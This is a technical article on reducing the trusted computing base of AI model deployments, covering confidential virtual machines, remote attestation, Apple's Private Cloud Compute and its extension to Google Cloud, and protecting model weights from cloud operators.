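# Shrinking the trusted computing base of an AI deployment: which administrators, packages and network paths can be removed

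## What a trusted computing base is and who is in it by default

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, software and people whose failure or malice could break a stated security property. The property might be that only the user reads a prompt sent to a language model, or that nobody copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it can do. The trust boundary separates the TCB from everything else, which can fail or turn hostile without breaking the property.

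When a company serves a model from a conventional cloud, the trusted computing base is large, including the cloud provider's staff, the company's own engineers, hundreds of software packages and every open network route. Most of these don't need access to prompts. They have it because ordinary servers keep data unencrypted in memory while processing it, and because routine operations assume that someone can log in and inspect the server. Removing parties from the base usually makes operations less convenient, since nobody can repair a server in place without being able to log in to it.

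### Where the term comes from

The case for a small trusted computing base is older than the term. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. Levchenko (2017) reproduced that page in full for *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. One principle, "economy of mechanism", is to keep a protection system as simple and small as possible. A flaw that opens an unwanted access path goes unnoticed in normal use because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which succeeds only on a small and simple design. Another principle, "least privilege", is to give every program and user only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs an auditor has to read when somebody suspects misuse.

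Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, used the term for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. These were a security kernel, the small core that checks accesses, and some "trusted processes" around it. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why the trusted processes were a problem. Kernel designers had hoped to put all security-critical code in one place and prove only that code correct, but this failed for programs such as the printer queue. On a military system the queue program must read documents of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. It should delete the files after printing, but the kernel forbids a program to change anything at a lower level than its own, because it could leak secrets by doing so. Designers therefore exempted the queue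 program from the rule, along with backup programs and parts of the network interface, and each exemption added a program that could leak secrets. Rushby concluded that one would have to verify the kernel and all the trusted processes together, and that nobody had a formal statement of what to prove.

Rushby's remedy was to separate a system's components. One of his examples was a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts the traffic. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, and it needs an unencrypted side channel to pass packet headers to the software on the network's side. Rushby's design puts each piece in its own box, with fixed wires between the boxes, and a small program on the side channel, the "censor", checks that whatever passes looks like legitimate headers. The censor is then the only software with a security-critical task. Even if the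 large program is full of bugs, it can leak data only at a low rate. Much of the recent work on AI servers takes the same approach, with hardware-isolated virtual machines in place of the boxes.

The US Defense Department made the term "trusted computing base" official in its 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, quotes the definition as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", meaning the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. People appear in it only as administrators who must enter correct parameters, such as a user's clearance. The National Research Council, in *Computers at Risk* (1991), noted that the department had directed the book largely at vendors of centralised systems, and regarded it as an interim stage. This definition is too narrow for a cloud service,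 where administrators at two or three different firms may have working access to the same machine.

### Trusted by whom, and for what

In computer security, calling something trusted is closer to a warning than a compliment. Trusted components are, in Gollmann's words, "those that can hurt you", while trustworthy components come with evidence that they will not. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* gives the example of a US National Security Agency employee who is seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. He is trusted, because the agency gave him the ability to do the damage, but he is not trustworthy. Background checks, code review and audits are attempts to make trusted parties trustworthy, whereas shrinking the TCB reduces the number of parties able to do harm.

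Anderson also warns that people use "system" to mean anything from a single component to a product together with its staff, management and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to mean the component, so a certificate for a processor is not evidence about the on-call engineer.

The base also depends on which security property is in question. Under the *Security Model* for Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted service from the AI company Cohere, neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read prompts and responses. The same document lists remaining risks, including that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the environment and that observers can still record the timing and size of requests. The operator is therefore outside the base for the confidentiality of a prompt but inside it for availability, so a claim to have removed the operator is incomplete unless the property is specified.

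An assumption can hide a similar gap. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a design in which the cloud provider cannot read a running machine's data but still controls how the machine is set up. Its security model assumes that the provider follows the protocol faithfully, because detected tampering would destroy the customer trust its business depends on. That may well be true of a large provider, but the provider is still in the trusted computing base for some properties, and the evidence that it can be trusted is its commercial motive.

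### One ordinary deployment

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and trains it further on its own customer records. Only the adapted weights are secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, notes that the organisation that adapted the model may then count as the model owner. The company rents servers with GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. Each server is a virtual machine, or guest, on a physical host, where a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among guests. Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many servers, starts the containers (packaged programs) that hold the inference engine, the software that loads the model and answers requests.

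A prompt arrives over an encrypted connection, which commonly ends at a load balancer in front of the servers. From there it goes to the inference engine, where it is held unencrypted in the guest's memory and then in the GPU's, and it is often copied to a log. The weights are loaded from storage into the same two memories. By default, all of the following can read the prompt, copy the weights, or help someone else do so.

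| Party | Default access |
|---|---|
| Hardware maker | A flaw or hidden function in the processor, GPU or firmware undermines every protection built on top of it |
| Host software | The hypervisor and host operating system can read the guest's memory |
| Cloud staff | Host administrators have the reach of the host software, and technicians can handle the machine itself |
| Cluster administrators | Kubernetes rights allow them to open a command line in a container, read stored passwords or change which image runs |
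| The company's engineers | They hold remote logins, debugging tools and credentials for the storage that contains the weights |
| Guest system | The operating system in the virtual machine controls the memory of every program it runs |
| Packages | Each library in the inference engine runs with the engine's own access |
| Build system | Whoever controls it can add code to the image that the source does not contain |
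| Logging services | Request logs, crash dumps and traces can carry prompts to other machines and other firms |
| Network routes | An open inbound route lets an attacker in, and an open outbound route (egress) lets stolen data out |

Published lists vary in what they count. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, from the documentation of a project for private model hosting, lists layers but no people: hardware, hypervisor, guest operating system, application code and weights. The weights are included because anyone who tampers with them can change the model's outputs. Cohere's list is organised by organisation instead, with the infrastructure provider, serving platform, model provider and service operator. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, names cloud providers, cluster administrators and other tenants as possible attackers. Other tenants are customers whose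 guests share the host. They have access only if the hypervisor or the hardware fails to keep guests apart, so the table covers them under its hypervisor and hardware entries.

The build system and the cluster administrators deserve more suspicion than they usually get. An attacker who controls the build system can place code where the prompts and weights are unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the risk does not require an attacker, because if one party to a deployment controls the build alone, the others have no assurance that it added nothing. Cluster administrators get part of their power from the control plane, the management interfaces that create, duplicate, reconfigure and delete servers. Those interfaces can remain open even after a firm closes every login on a machine.

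### A client's connection to a confidential machine

Encryption has long protected data on disks and in transit. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the remaining gap as data in use, which is unencrypted in memory while a program works on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes most of that gap by using hardware to isolate an area of memory that the host and its administrators cannot normally read or alter. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and required purpose-built software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* recounts. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) runs a whole virtual machine as a TEE, so ordinary software works inside it. CVMs usually rely on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP processor features, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a matching mode.

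Suppose the company moves its model into such a machine. A connection then goes roughly as follows.

1. The host starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so a host administrator who dumps that memory gets nothing usable.
2. As the machine loads its firmware, operating system and inference software, the platform computes a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. These hashes are the measurements.
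3. The machine generates a pair of keys in its protected memory. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the measurements and the public key, using a signing key whose authority goes back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The weights sit encrypted in ordinary cloud storage. The machine sends its attestation to a key management service, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with a policy. If they match, the service encrypts the key for the weights to the machine's public key and sends it back. This is key release, and only the attested machine can open the reply.
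5. The user's software checks an attestation too, against the measurements of the release it expects, and refuses to connect if they differ.
6. It then encrypts the prompt to a key that exists only inside the machine. The load balancer passes on ciphertext. The machine decrypts the prompt, sends it to the GPU over an encrypted link, and encrypts the answer for the way back.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, names these roles. The machine is the attester and produces evidence, a verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party, here the key service or the user's software, decides what to do with the result. In Cohere's product the verifier is a service that Intel runs. That service is part of the trusted computing base, and so is the pipeline that builds the image and registers its measurements. Cohere also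 lists the processor and GPU with their firmware, the container images and the policy that governs them, and the customer's own computer. Attestation can show which version of the firmware is running, but some of the firmware is closed source, so nobody outside the vendors can read it.

Compared with the table, the trusted computing base for confidentiality no longer includes host software, host administrators or the network between client and machine. It also excludes cluster administrators if the attested configuration leaves them no way in. The guest system, the packages and the build system remain, because attestation identifies the code but gives no evidence that it is free of flaws. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, explains that such a machine still runs a full operating system and network services, so an attacker who gets in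 through a network flaw or a poisoned package can install hidden software and send the weights out. The isolation also makes the intruder harder to detect, because the hypervisor can no longer inspect the machine's memory for signs of a break-in.

Key release is also vulnerable to anyone who can edit its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner that keeps encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and the key in Amazon's key service. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can change one policy to give himself permission to decrypt the weights, without touching the TEE. The owner can instead run its own key service or put one inside the TEE, but both options are hard to engineer.

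How much protection the hardware provides is also disputed. In *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Ryan Hurst argues that cloud TEEs do not protect against the operator at all, because the provider physically possesses every server, its guests share processor components, and researchers keep finding attacks that exploit both facts. Cohere concedes part of this by listing side channels and deep physical access among its residual risks. The disagreement is mostly about which attacker to assume. The hardware is a serious obstacle to an administrator with only software access, but Hurst's reading looks safer when a determined provider can physically tamper with the machine.

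### Three ways to remove a party

The simplest way to remove a party from the trusted computing base is to delete its access. BlindLlama's *Hardened systems* describes a server image without SSH, the standard remote login program, with little or no telemetry to outside services and only the necessary network ports open. The operating system runs entirely in memory, so no prompt is written to disk. Deletion takes little effort and is easy to understand, but repairs then require a new image. Whoever builds that image can put the login back, so an outsider needs attestation to know that the access is still gone.

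Blocking leaves the party in place but makes its access useless. For example, the cloud provider still owns the memory chips, but they hold ciphertext. Blocking works on parties that nobody can remove, such as the owner of the building. It is only as strong as the hardware or cryptography behind it.

Exposure makes misuse publicly visible. Hurst's example is Certificate Transparency, in which browsers reject a website's certificate unless it appears in a public append-only log. An authority that issues a fraudulent certificate therefore leaves a record that anyone monitoring the log can find. Software publishers can log their releases in the same way, and client software can refuse to connect to any machine whose measurements are not in the log. Exposure suits the people who write and build the image, because hardware cannot block people whose job is to decide what the code does.

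This is a weaker result than the other two. A transparency log leaves the publisher in the TCB, because a publisher who logs a malicious release can still read the prompts of everyone who connects before somebody reads the log and objects. The publisher is just much more likely to be caught. Hurst, on Unmitigated Risk, counts a log as reducing the number of parties a user has to trust by one, which is too generous under the definition of a TCB. The log also does nothing if clients accept unlogged releases or if nobody checks it.

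### What a smaller base is worth

The more trusted parts a system has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If there are *n* parts, and each fails in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 18% with 200 parts and about 2% with 20. To get the same reduction without removing anything, the engineers would have to make each of the 200 parts ten times less likely to fail.

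But independence is a poor assumption. One stolen maintainer account can poison a dozen packages, one compromised build server can poison all of them, and a processor flaw such as Spectre affects every machine with that design. Without the assumption, the same figures put the chance of a failure anywhere from 0.1%, if the 200 parts always fail together, to 20%, if no two ever fail in the same year. The independent case is near the top of that range. Real systems probably fall below it, with failures that are rarer but affect more parts at once.

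Removing ten packages that share a maintainer and a build server eliminates closer to one source of failure than ten. Parts also differ in risk, since an attacker is more likely to get in through a library that handles raw network input than through one that formats dates. Some engineers think the interfaces between parts matter more than the number of parts.

In 2026 Dino Dai Zovi, a security engineer whom Hurst quotes, gave a new reason for removal. He reasoned that if AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws 10 to 100 times more easily, "excess attack surface" has become a greater liability by the same factor. Defenders should therefore make reducing it, and the TCB with it, their first priority. Hurst adds that the principles are fifty years old and only the deadline is new. Firms could plan to clean up an oversized TCB within five years because it was unlikely to matter on any given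 day, but they cannot leave it that long on a horizon of six months.

The factor of 10 to 100 is assumed, not measured. It also applies to software flaws and is little help in estimating other risks, such as an administrator being bribed. But the formula shows what would follow if the chance of failure rose in proportion.

| Chance that one part fails | 200 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
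| 1% | 87% | 18% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 88% |

After a tenfold rise, the small system is as exposed as the large one was before. After a hundredfold rise, both are badly exposed, so removal alone is not enough at the upper end of Dai Zovi's range.

Recent writing leans towards the view that attackers gain more than defenders for now. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, argues that if the best AI tools stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across their whole attack surface, while an attacker pays only for the part he targets. Eric Rescorla, in a working draft on AI security policy signed ekr (2026), judges that the present situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

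The counterargument is that defenders can run the same tools on their own code. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* agrees, but says AI shrinks the vulnerable surface only where defenders fix the flaws they find. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a possible future in which networks find and patch their own flaws, and predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software that defenders can search but cannot reliably patch. Both points favour removal, since defenders don't have to search or patch a part that has been removed.

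Hurst adds that people outside a small base must also be able to verify it. An attacker who replaces a small service with a lookalike gets the same access he would have had before the service was shrunk, and has less to imitate.

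## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: servers without administrator access

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in June 2024, answers requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs when the models on the device are too small to handle them. Apple designed it to keep user data from the company's own site engineers, who run the servers, and to let outsiders verify that protection.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post in which its security engineers presented the design, explains that a large model can only process a prompt that is unencrypted. Apple therefore cannot protect prompts the way it protects iMessage, whose servers only pass on ciphertext. In an ordinary data centre, engineers can log in to the machine that holds the prompt, and rules about who may log in do little to limit what happens afterwards. Apple gives examples of data exposed during routine work, such as an administrator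 who copies user data by mistake while backing up a live server during an outage, or a load balancer that logs thousands of requests while somebody is troubleshooting. Ransomware gangs also steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

Apple set five requirements for the service:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs. Nobody but the user can see the data, even during processing.
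- Enforceable guarantees are promises that technical means can enforce. PCC must not depend on parts that nobody can constrain, such as a load balancer that decrypts traffic.
- No privileged runtime access means that site engineers have no interface for getting around the protections, even in a severe outage, and no way to add one while a server is running.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot go after one chosen user's data without attacking the whole system broadly enough to risk detection.
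- Verifiable transparency means that outside researchers can check these properties, and can check that the software they inspected is the software in production.

The ban on privileged access removes administrators from the trusted computing base. Without transparency, the ban would offer much less protection, because Apple could quietly reverse it in the next release.

### One request, from phone to server and back

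In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it sends summarisation requests to Private Cloud Compute but handles proofreading on the device. The device makes this choice without telling the user and has no setting to use only local models.

The phone first needs credentials that show it may use the service but do not reveal its owner. It identifies itself to an identity service and receives a long-lived token, which it exchanges at a separate service for a batch of one-time tokens to use for requests. Both kinds rely on blind signatures, which let a service sign something without seeing it. In the simplest version, the phone picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m·rᵉ*, where *e* is the service's public exponent. The service raises this to its secret exponent *d* and returns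 *mᵈ·r* (all arithmetic is modulo a large public number). The phone divides by *r* to get *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a token the service has never seen. When the token comes back, the service can check the signature but cannot tell which phone obtained it.

Next, a load balancer offers the phone a small set of servers (Apple calls them nodes) that are probably free. For each node, the phone checks a certificate that Apple issued to that machine. It also checks the node's attestation and looks for the attested measurements in a public, append-only log of PCC releases. The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public keys of the nodes that passed. A node with unlisted software may receive the ciphertext but can't decrypt it. Enforceability and transparency both depend on this check, and nobody who runs the servers can waive it because the phone performs it.

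The encrypted request then goes through a relay that another company operates. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple's gateway receives the request without the address. Dittmar and colleagues note that this separation lasts only as long as Apple and the relay operator do not share addresses. The gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on. Load balancers and gateways can read a little metadata, such as which model the request needs, but have no key to decrypt the rest.

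The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token that came inside it, runs the model and sends back the answer. Then it deletes the data. It also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handled requests, in case any data remains there by mistake.

More complicated requests now involve several nodes. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' published documents, captured an updated version of Apple's security guide for PCC on 7 July 2026. Its contents list describes "transitive trust", in which one node checks the attestations of others on behalf of the user's device. The device then depends on the first node's checks being as strict as its own.

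### Running a server that nobody can log in to

The original PCC nodes are custom Apple servers. Their operating system is a cut-down version of the foundations of iOS and macOS, without the tools that data centre staff normally use.

| Usual in a data centre | On a PCC node |
|---|---|
| Remote shell | None, including during an outage |
| Interactive debugging | None, and the supporting tools are absent too |
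| Developer Mode, Apple's switch for testing software | Nobody can turn it on |
| General-purpose logging | A fixed set of structured logs and metrics that Apple reviews beforehand |
| Installing programs on a running server | Only code on a signed list can run, and the list cannot change while the node is running |
| Lasting local storage | A disk volume with a new encryption key at each restart |

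PCC nodes have no shell, and code signing prevents an engineer or an intruder from installing one later. A node can run only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for it. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads this list at startup. The rule also forbids just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new executable code as it runs. Trail of Bits, a security firm, points out in *PCC*, its review of the announcement, that machine learning software widely uses this technique to speed up Python, and that it has long been a source of serious flaws. Apple instead wrote its own inference software in Swift, a compiled language.

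The Secure Enclave also generates a random key for the node's data volume each time it restarts and does not store the key, so anything a faulty program writes to that volume becomes unreadable after the enclave's next restart.

Logs were harder to replace, because engineers need to know when a node is failing. A normal logging system accepts any text, so one careless line of code can copy a prompt to a monitoring server. Apple accepted less insight into its own service in order to keep its staff out, and only fields that it specified and reviewed in advance can leave a PCC node. An engineer with an unfamiliar fault may find that none of the fields describes it, and cannot add another without a new release. Trail of Bits adds that the limit could hurt the people responsible for the model. The permitted metrics probably serve to keep servers running, so staff may not notice when users' requests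 drift away from what the model was trained on and its answers get worse.

A flaw made public in 2026 shows how the replacement can fail. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that an outside researcher found a mistake in the program that installs software packages while a node starts. A crafted package could place files outside its own folder, on the writable disk volume. The node's logging service read its configuration from that volume, so the researcher could send the node's telemetry to his own server. The files survived because this stage of startup restarts only the ordinary programs and apparently doesn't change the disk key.

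The data leaked in his test was metadata, such as which app made a request, how many tokens it contained and how long the answer took. That is much less serious than leaked prompts, though the length and timing of requests can be revealing. The gap in attestation is more worrying. Attestation covered the installed software but not the files on the writable volume, so a tampered node could look the same as a clean one to every phone. The researcher worked only in Apple's test environment and received $150,000. According to the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would need a privileged network position, and Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3.

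Administrators also keep some remote control over the nodes by design, though Apple has removed open-ended access and limited them to a short list of actions. The July contents list that ConductAtlas recorded includes properties that staff can configure at runtime and "privacy-aware" functions for management, observation and debugging.

### Why an attacker cannot choose the victim

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the hardware of some nodes and read the data they process. PCC is meant to make such an attack of little use to anyone seeking a particular person's data.

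The load balancer receives neither the user's identity nor their internet address, so it cannot single out one person's requests and send them to a compromised node. Each request is also readable only by the few nodes for which the phone encrypted the key. Apple's announcement does not include figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes and the load balancer offers 20 for each request, chosen evenly. An attacker who controls one node can read at most 0.2% of requests. A person who sends ten requests a day would then have one exposed about every 50 days, or about every five days if ten nodes were compromised.

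The design limits how often an attacker sees a given person's requests but does not prevent it entirely. The attacker also has to recognise whose requests they are. Hiding the sender does not help when the prompt contains a name and address, and Trail of Bits notes that there is practically no way to filter personal details out of the text.

An attacker who controls both a node and the load balancer could send far more traffic to the compromised node. Apple says outsiders can statistically audit how nodes are selected. Trail of Bits doubts that this would work, because an attacker with that much control could fake the statistics unless the auditors measure traffic on the network itself.

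The tokens are weaker than Apple's documents suggest. Dittmar and colleagues found that each one-time token contains a value computed from the long-lived token and a random salt. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device, but not whose device it is. Apple gives all three only to the node that handles the request, so the risk is small unless an attacker controls that node.

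The researchers then altered tokens on their own devices to see what the servers would accept:

- Tokens from a different Mac worked, although Apple's documentation says that the servers check whether the one-time token came from the long-lived one.
- The same one-time token worked between two and five times.
- A long-lived token with its signature overwritten by zeros still worked, although the source code that Apple published contains a check of that signature.

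These gaps mostly concern who may use the service, and none exposes a prompt. They matter here because the production servers did not behave as described in Apple's documentation and source code, and nobody outside Apple had reported this until researchers tested the live service.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to another company's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company's newest models, built with technology from Google's Gemini family, need Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use. The five requirements are the same, but the hardware is different.

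These servers run confidential virtual machines on Intel processors with TDX, alongside NVIDIA GPUs in their confidential mode. Google's Titan chip checks the startup process and the hardware platform, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's account of the project (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

Apple counts every component as part of the trusted computing base, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, so all of them must meet its rules on transparency and privileged access. Most users of confidential virtual machines treat the host as hostile and rely on memory encryption to protect against it, so they have no reason to care what software it runs. Apple decided not to rely on encryption alone, because attackers with privileged access to a host may still learn something through side channels, such as the timing of operations.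 Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the two companies built an open-source host stack for PCC so that outsiders could inspect it.

Counting the host as part of the trusted computing base makes the base larger on paper, but it also gave Apple a reason to stop Google's administrators from logging in to it. If Apple had left the host out, they would still have had that access. An attacker who breaks the memory encryption still needs a way into a host that offers no login. This seems the better choice for anyone who can get it, but few customers could persuade a cloud provider to build a special host for them.

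One of three more protections Apple added is an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A machine that someone swapped or secretly added should not match the ledger. Apple does not say in the post whether phones check the ledger before sending a request.

The attested keys sit in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. The software that reads users' requests is the easiest part to attack, because anyone can send it input. An intruder who takes over that software may read the requests passing through it, but should not be able to copy the keys and decrypt other traffic elsewhere. Rushby's 1981 design separated components for the same reason.

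The attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware that all the other measurements depend on. If there were only one, an attacker could forge an attestation with a stolen signing key or by exploiting a flawed chip, so a second root is used to make the attacker defeat both.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper about what PCC can prove, objects that the extension also gives users more vendors, firmware, attestation systems and supply chains to trust. Apple and its critics are both right, because they describe different kinds of failure. Suppose each of two vendors has a 1% chance of losing control of its attestation key in a given year, independently of the other. Requiring attestations from both lowers the chance of a successful forgery from 1% to 0.01%.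 But suppose each vendor's hardware also has a 1% chance of a flaw that leaks memory directly. An attacker needs only one such flaw, so adding the second vendor raises that risk from 1% to about 2%.

Apple alone approves the software in the expanded Private Cloud Compute, but Google supplies the Titan chip and runs the buildings. The statement in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud" is therefore true of software approval but too generous about the hardware. The article also reports a talk in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services from level 0, where users depend on the provider's policies, to level 3, which has defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Confidential computing alone does not reach level 3. Apple drew up this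 scale itself, but the earlier objections to relying on one processor feature support that assessment.

Apple said in June that it would ramp up the extension gradually "towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, which implies that early requests had fewer protections. In the same post, Apple said that the original PCC, on Apple's own chips, continues to power Apple Intelligence features. It also promised to publish all binaries, give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, and update the security guide later in the year. In July, the guide's table of contents had no chapter on Google Cloud. By 15 September, Apple had posted nothing newer about PCC on its security blog, so it had not announced there that the full protections were in place.

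The July guide describes many new functions on PCC, including agents that use tools and private lookups in databases outside the trust boundary. One agent handles a conversation over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state". Apple originally promised that a node would keep data only until it returned the response. Letting an agent remember the previous question requires a looser definition of "stateless". As PCC takes on more functions, its privacy depends more on how tightly Apple limits the state kept between requests.

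### Who can still break it

Apple remains in the trusted computing base because phones accept any release that it has signed and logged. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Under that wording, a malicious release could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple can examine it.

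Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. This adds less risk than it seems to, because a company willing to ship a malicious iPhone update could read the data directly on the phone, without PCC.

The build system also remains in the trusted computing base. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report*, an outside audit of how Apple prepares its own PCC servers, lists Bitbucket, GitHub, Jenkins and in-house tools among those used to build and deploy the software. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple offers no reproducible builds, so researchers cannot confirm that a published program came from the published source. They have to study the compiled program instead, without function names to make it easier to follow.

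The people who decide which machines count as PCC nodes are another risk, because a false certificate would let an attacker's server pose as a real one. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, seals the case and arms a tamper switch. When the server arrives, several teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. According to the audit, no single person can approve a node, and each node must pass five checks before an offline certificate authority signs its certificate. The authority may process thousands of nodes in one session, so staff use an automated toolkit, which also compares each node's measurements with the public log.

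The auditors concluded that these controls worked from May 2025 to April 2026, and Apple has published such a report every three months since July 2025. The audit is decent evidence about provisioning, but it does not cover how the AI service behaves, and the audit period ended before Apple announced the move to Google. Apple rents space from three data centre companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and the auditors did not test those companies' physical security. The audit describes PCC's trusted computing base as the Apple chip and its software, which leaves out everyone described in the last two paragraphs.

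Site engineers still keep the service available and could presumably take it down. Users don't have to trust these engineers to keep data confidential, as long as the software has no flaw that restores their access. Users must still trust the chip makers, which are Apple in the first version and Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Google in the Google version.

Outside researchers are not part of the trusted computing base because they have no access to user data. But the log restrains Apple only if somebody reads the releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, lets anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory run a nearly unmodified copy of the node software in a virtual machine, debug it and check the log for consistency. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with full permissions, up to $250,000 for one that exposes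 request data outside the trust boundary, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover.

An outsider found the flaw in the startup software using Apple's own tools, and Apple fixed it, which suggests that outside inspection works at least some of the time. The case also suggests that inspection takes a lot of skill and patience, and Apple keeps adding functions to inspect.

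### Trail of Bits' objections and Apple's answers

Trail of Bits wrote its review within days of the 2024 announcement, using only Apple's post. It considered the design excellent by the standards of conventional security. Its criticisms were mostly about machine learning and what outsiders would be able to verify, and some have held up better than others.

One concern was that Apple's custom technology might be too closed for a useful audit, and that nobody could judge the logging limits without seeing which fields were allowed. Apple addressed much of this in October 2024 by releasing the source code for the program that filters a node's logs, the code that creates and checks attestations, and the client software that enforces them. The release covers only selected components, and its licence restricts how the code can be used. The source also includes a signature check that does not appear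 in the servers' behaviour, which is a reason to treat published code as a guide to the system rather than proof of what it does.

Trail of Bits also objected that attestation gives users limited assurance when Apple owns the attestation keys. This objection still holds for servers with Apple's chips, because Apple makes the chip, runs the certificate authority and signs the software. The audits are evidence that Apple follows its own procedures. The Google version comes closer to answering the objection, since Apple alone could no longer forge every attestation there. However, Apple can still approve any software it likes, so it would have little need to forge attestations.

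The firm expected problems with Apple's GPUs, which had been tested less in AI servers than NVIDIA's. Earlier in 2024 it had published LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a shared GPU read another's language model output. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable at the time of the review. Swift's memory safety does not extend to code on the GPU, although non-targetability makes it harder for an attacker to share a machine with a chosen victim. Apple did not discuss the problem in its October post, and its test environment uses virtualised graphics, so it is probably poorly suited to finding leaks in the real hardware. Requests that go to Google now run on NVIDIA GPUs, so the concern about Apple's chips does not apply to them.

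The largest doubt was whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. A model retains traces of its training data in its weights, so training on users' requests would break the promise to retain nothing from them. Apple's 2024 post says that PCC uses personal data only to carry out the user's request, which rules out training if Apple keeps its word. Dittmar and colleagues found that the model gave consistent answers from December 2025 to early March 2026, with no sign that earlier requests influenced later ones. A stateless service would give these results, but so would one that quietly saved prompts for later training.

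Attestation cannot establish that a program obeys a privacy policy, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out. Somebody has to read each release of the program to find out whether it saves anything.

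## Confidential virtual machines: keeping the cloud operator away from model weights

Apple wrote most of the software for Private Cloud Compute and designed the chips for the first version. A developer who runs a proprietary model on another company's servers controls neither the hardware nor the host software, but has to keep the weights from that company.

Developers have mostly avoided this problem by serving their models from machines they control, so customers have to send their data out. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture for confidential virtual machines describes an alternative in which the developer delivers the encrypted model to the customer's own data centre or cloud account, where a confidential virtual machine decrypts and runs it. The customer's data stays in an environment the customer controls, but the customer cannot copy the model. NVIDIA's *Confidential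 AI Solutions* lists two such projects on customers' premises, one by Dell and SpaceXAI for proprietary model weights and one by Deepgram and the security company Fortanix for voice models.

### Three parties and what each can still see

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish a model owner, a data owner who sends the prompts, and a service provider that supplies the machines. Inference needs the weights and the prompt unencrypted at the same time. Some cryptographic methods compute on encrypted data, but *Confidential LLM Inference* puts their overhead at up to 10,000x. Some machine therefore has to hold both unencrypted, and the aim is to use one that none of the three parties can inspect.

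| Party | Can see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the guest image and requests for the key | Prompts, answers and the customer's logs |
| Data owner | Its own prompts and answers, and any logs it permits | The weights and their key |
| Infrastructure provider | Encrypted weights and traffic, and when machines start and stop | The weights, their key and the guest's memory |

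In NVIDIA's main case, the customer owns the data and provides the infrastructure. The prompts never leave the customer's control, so they are easy to protect, but protecting the weights is harder because they are kept in the customer's building and the customer might want to copy them.

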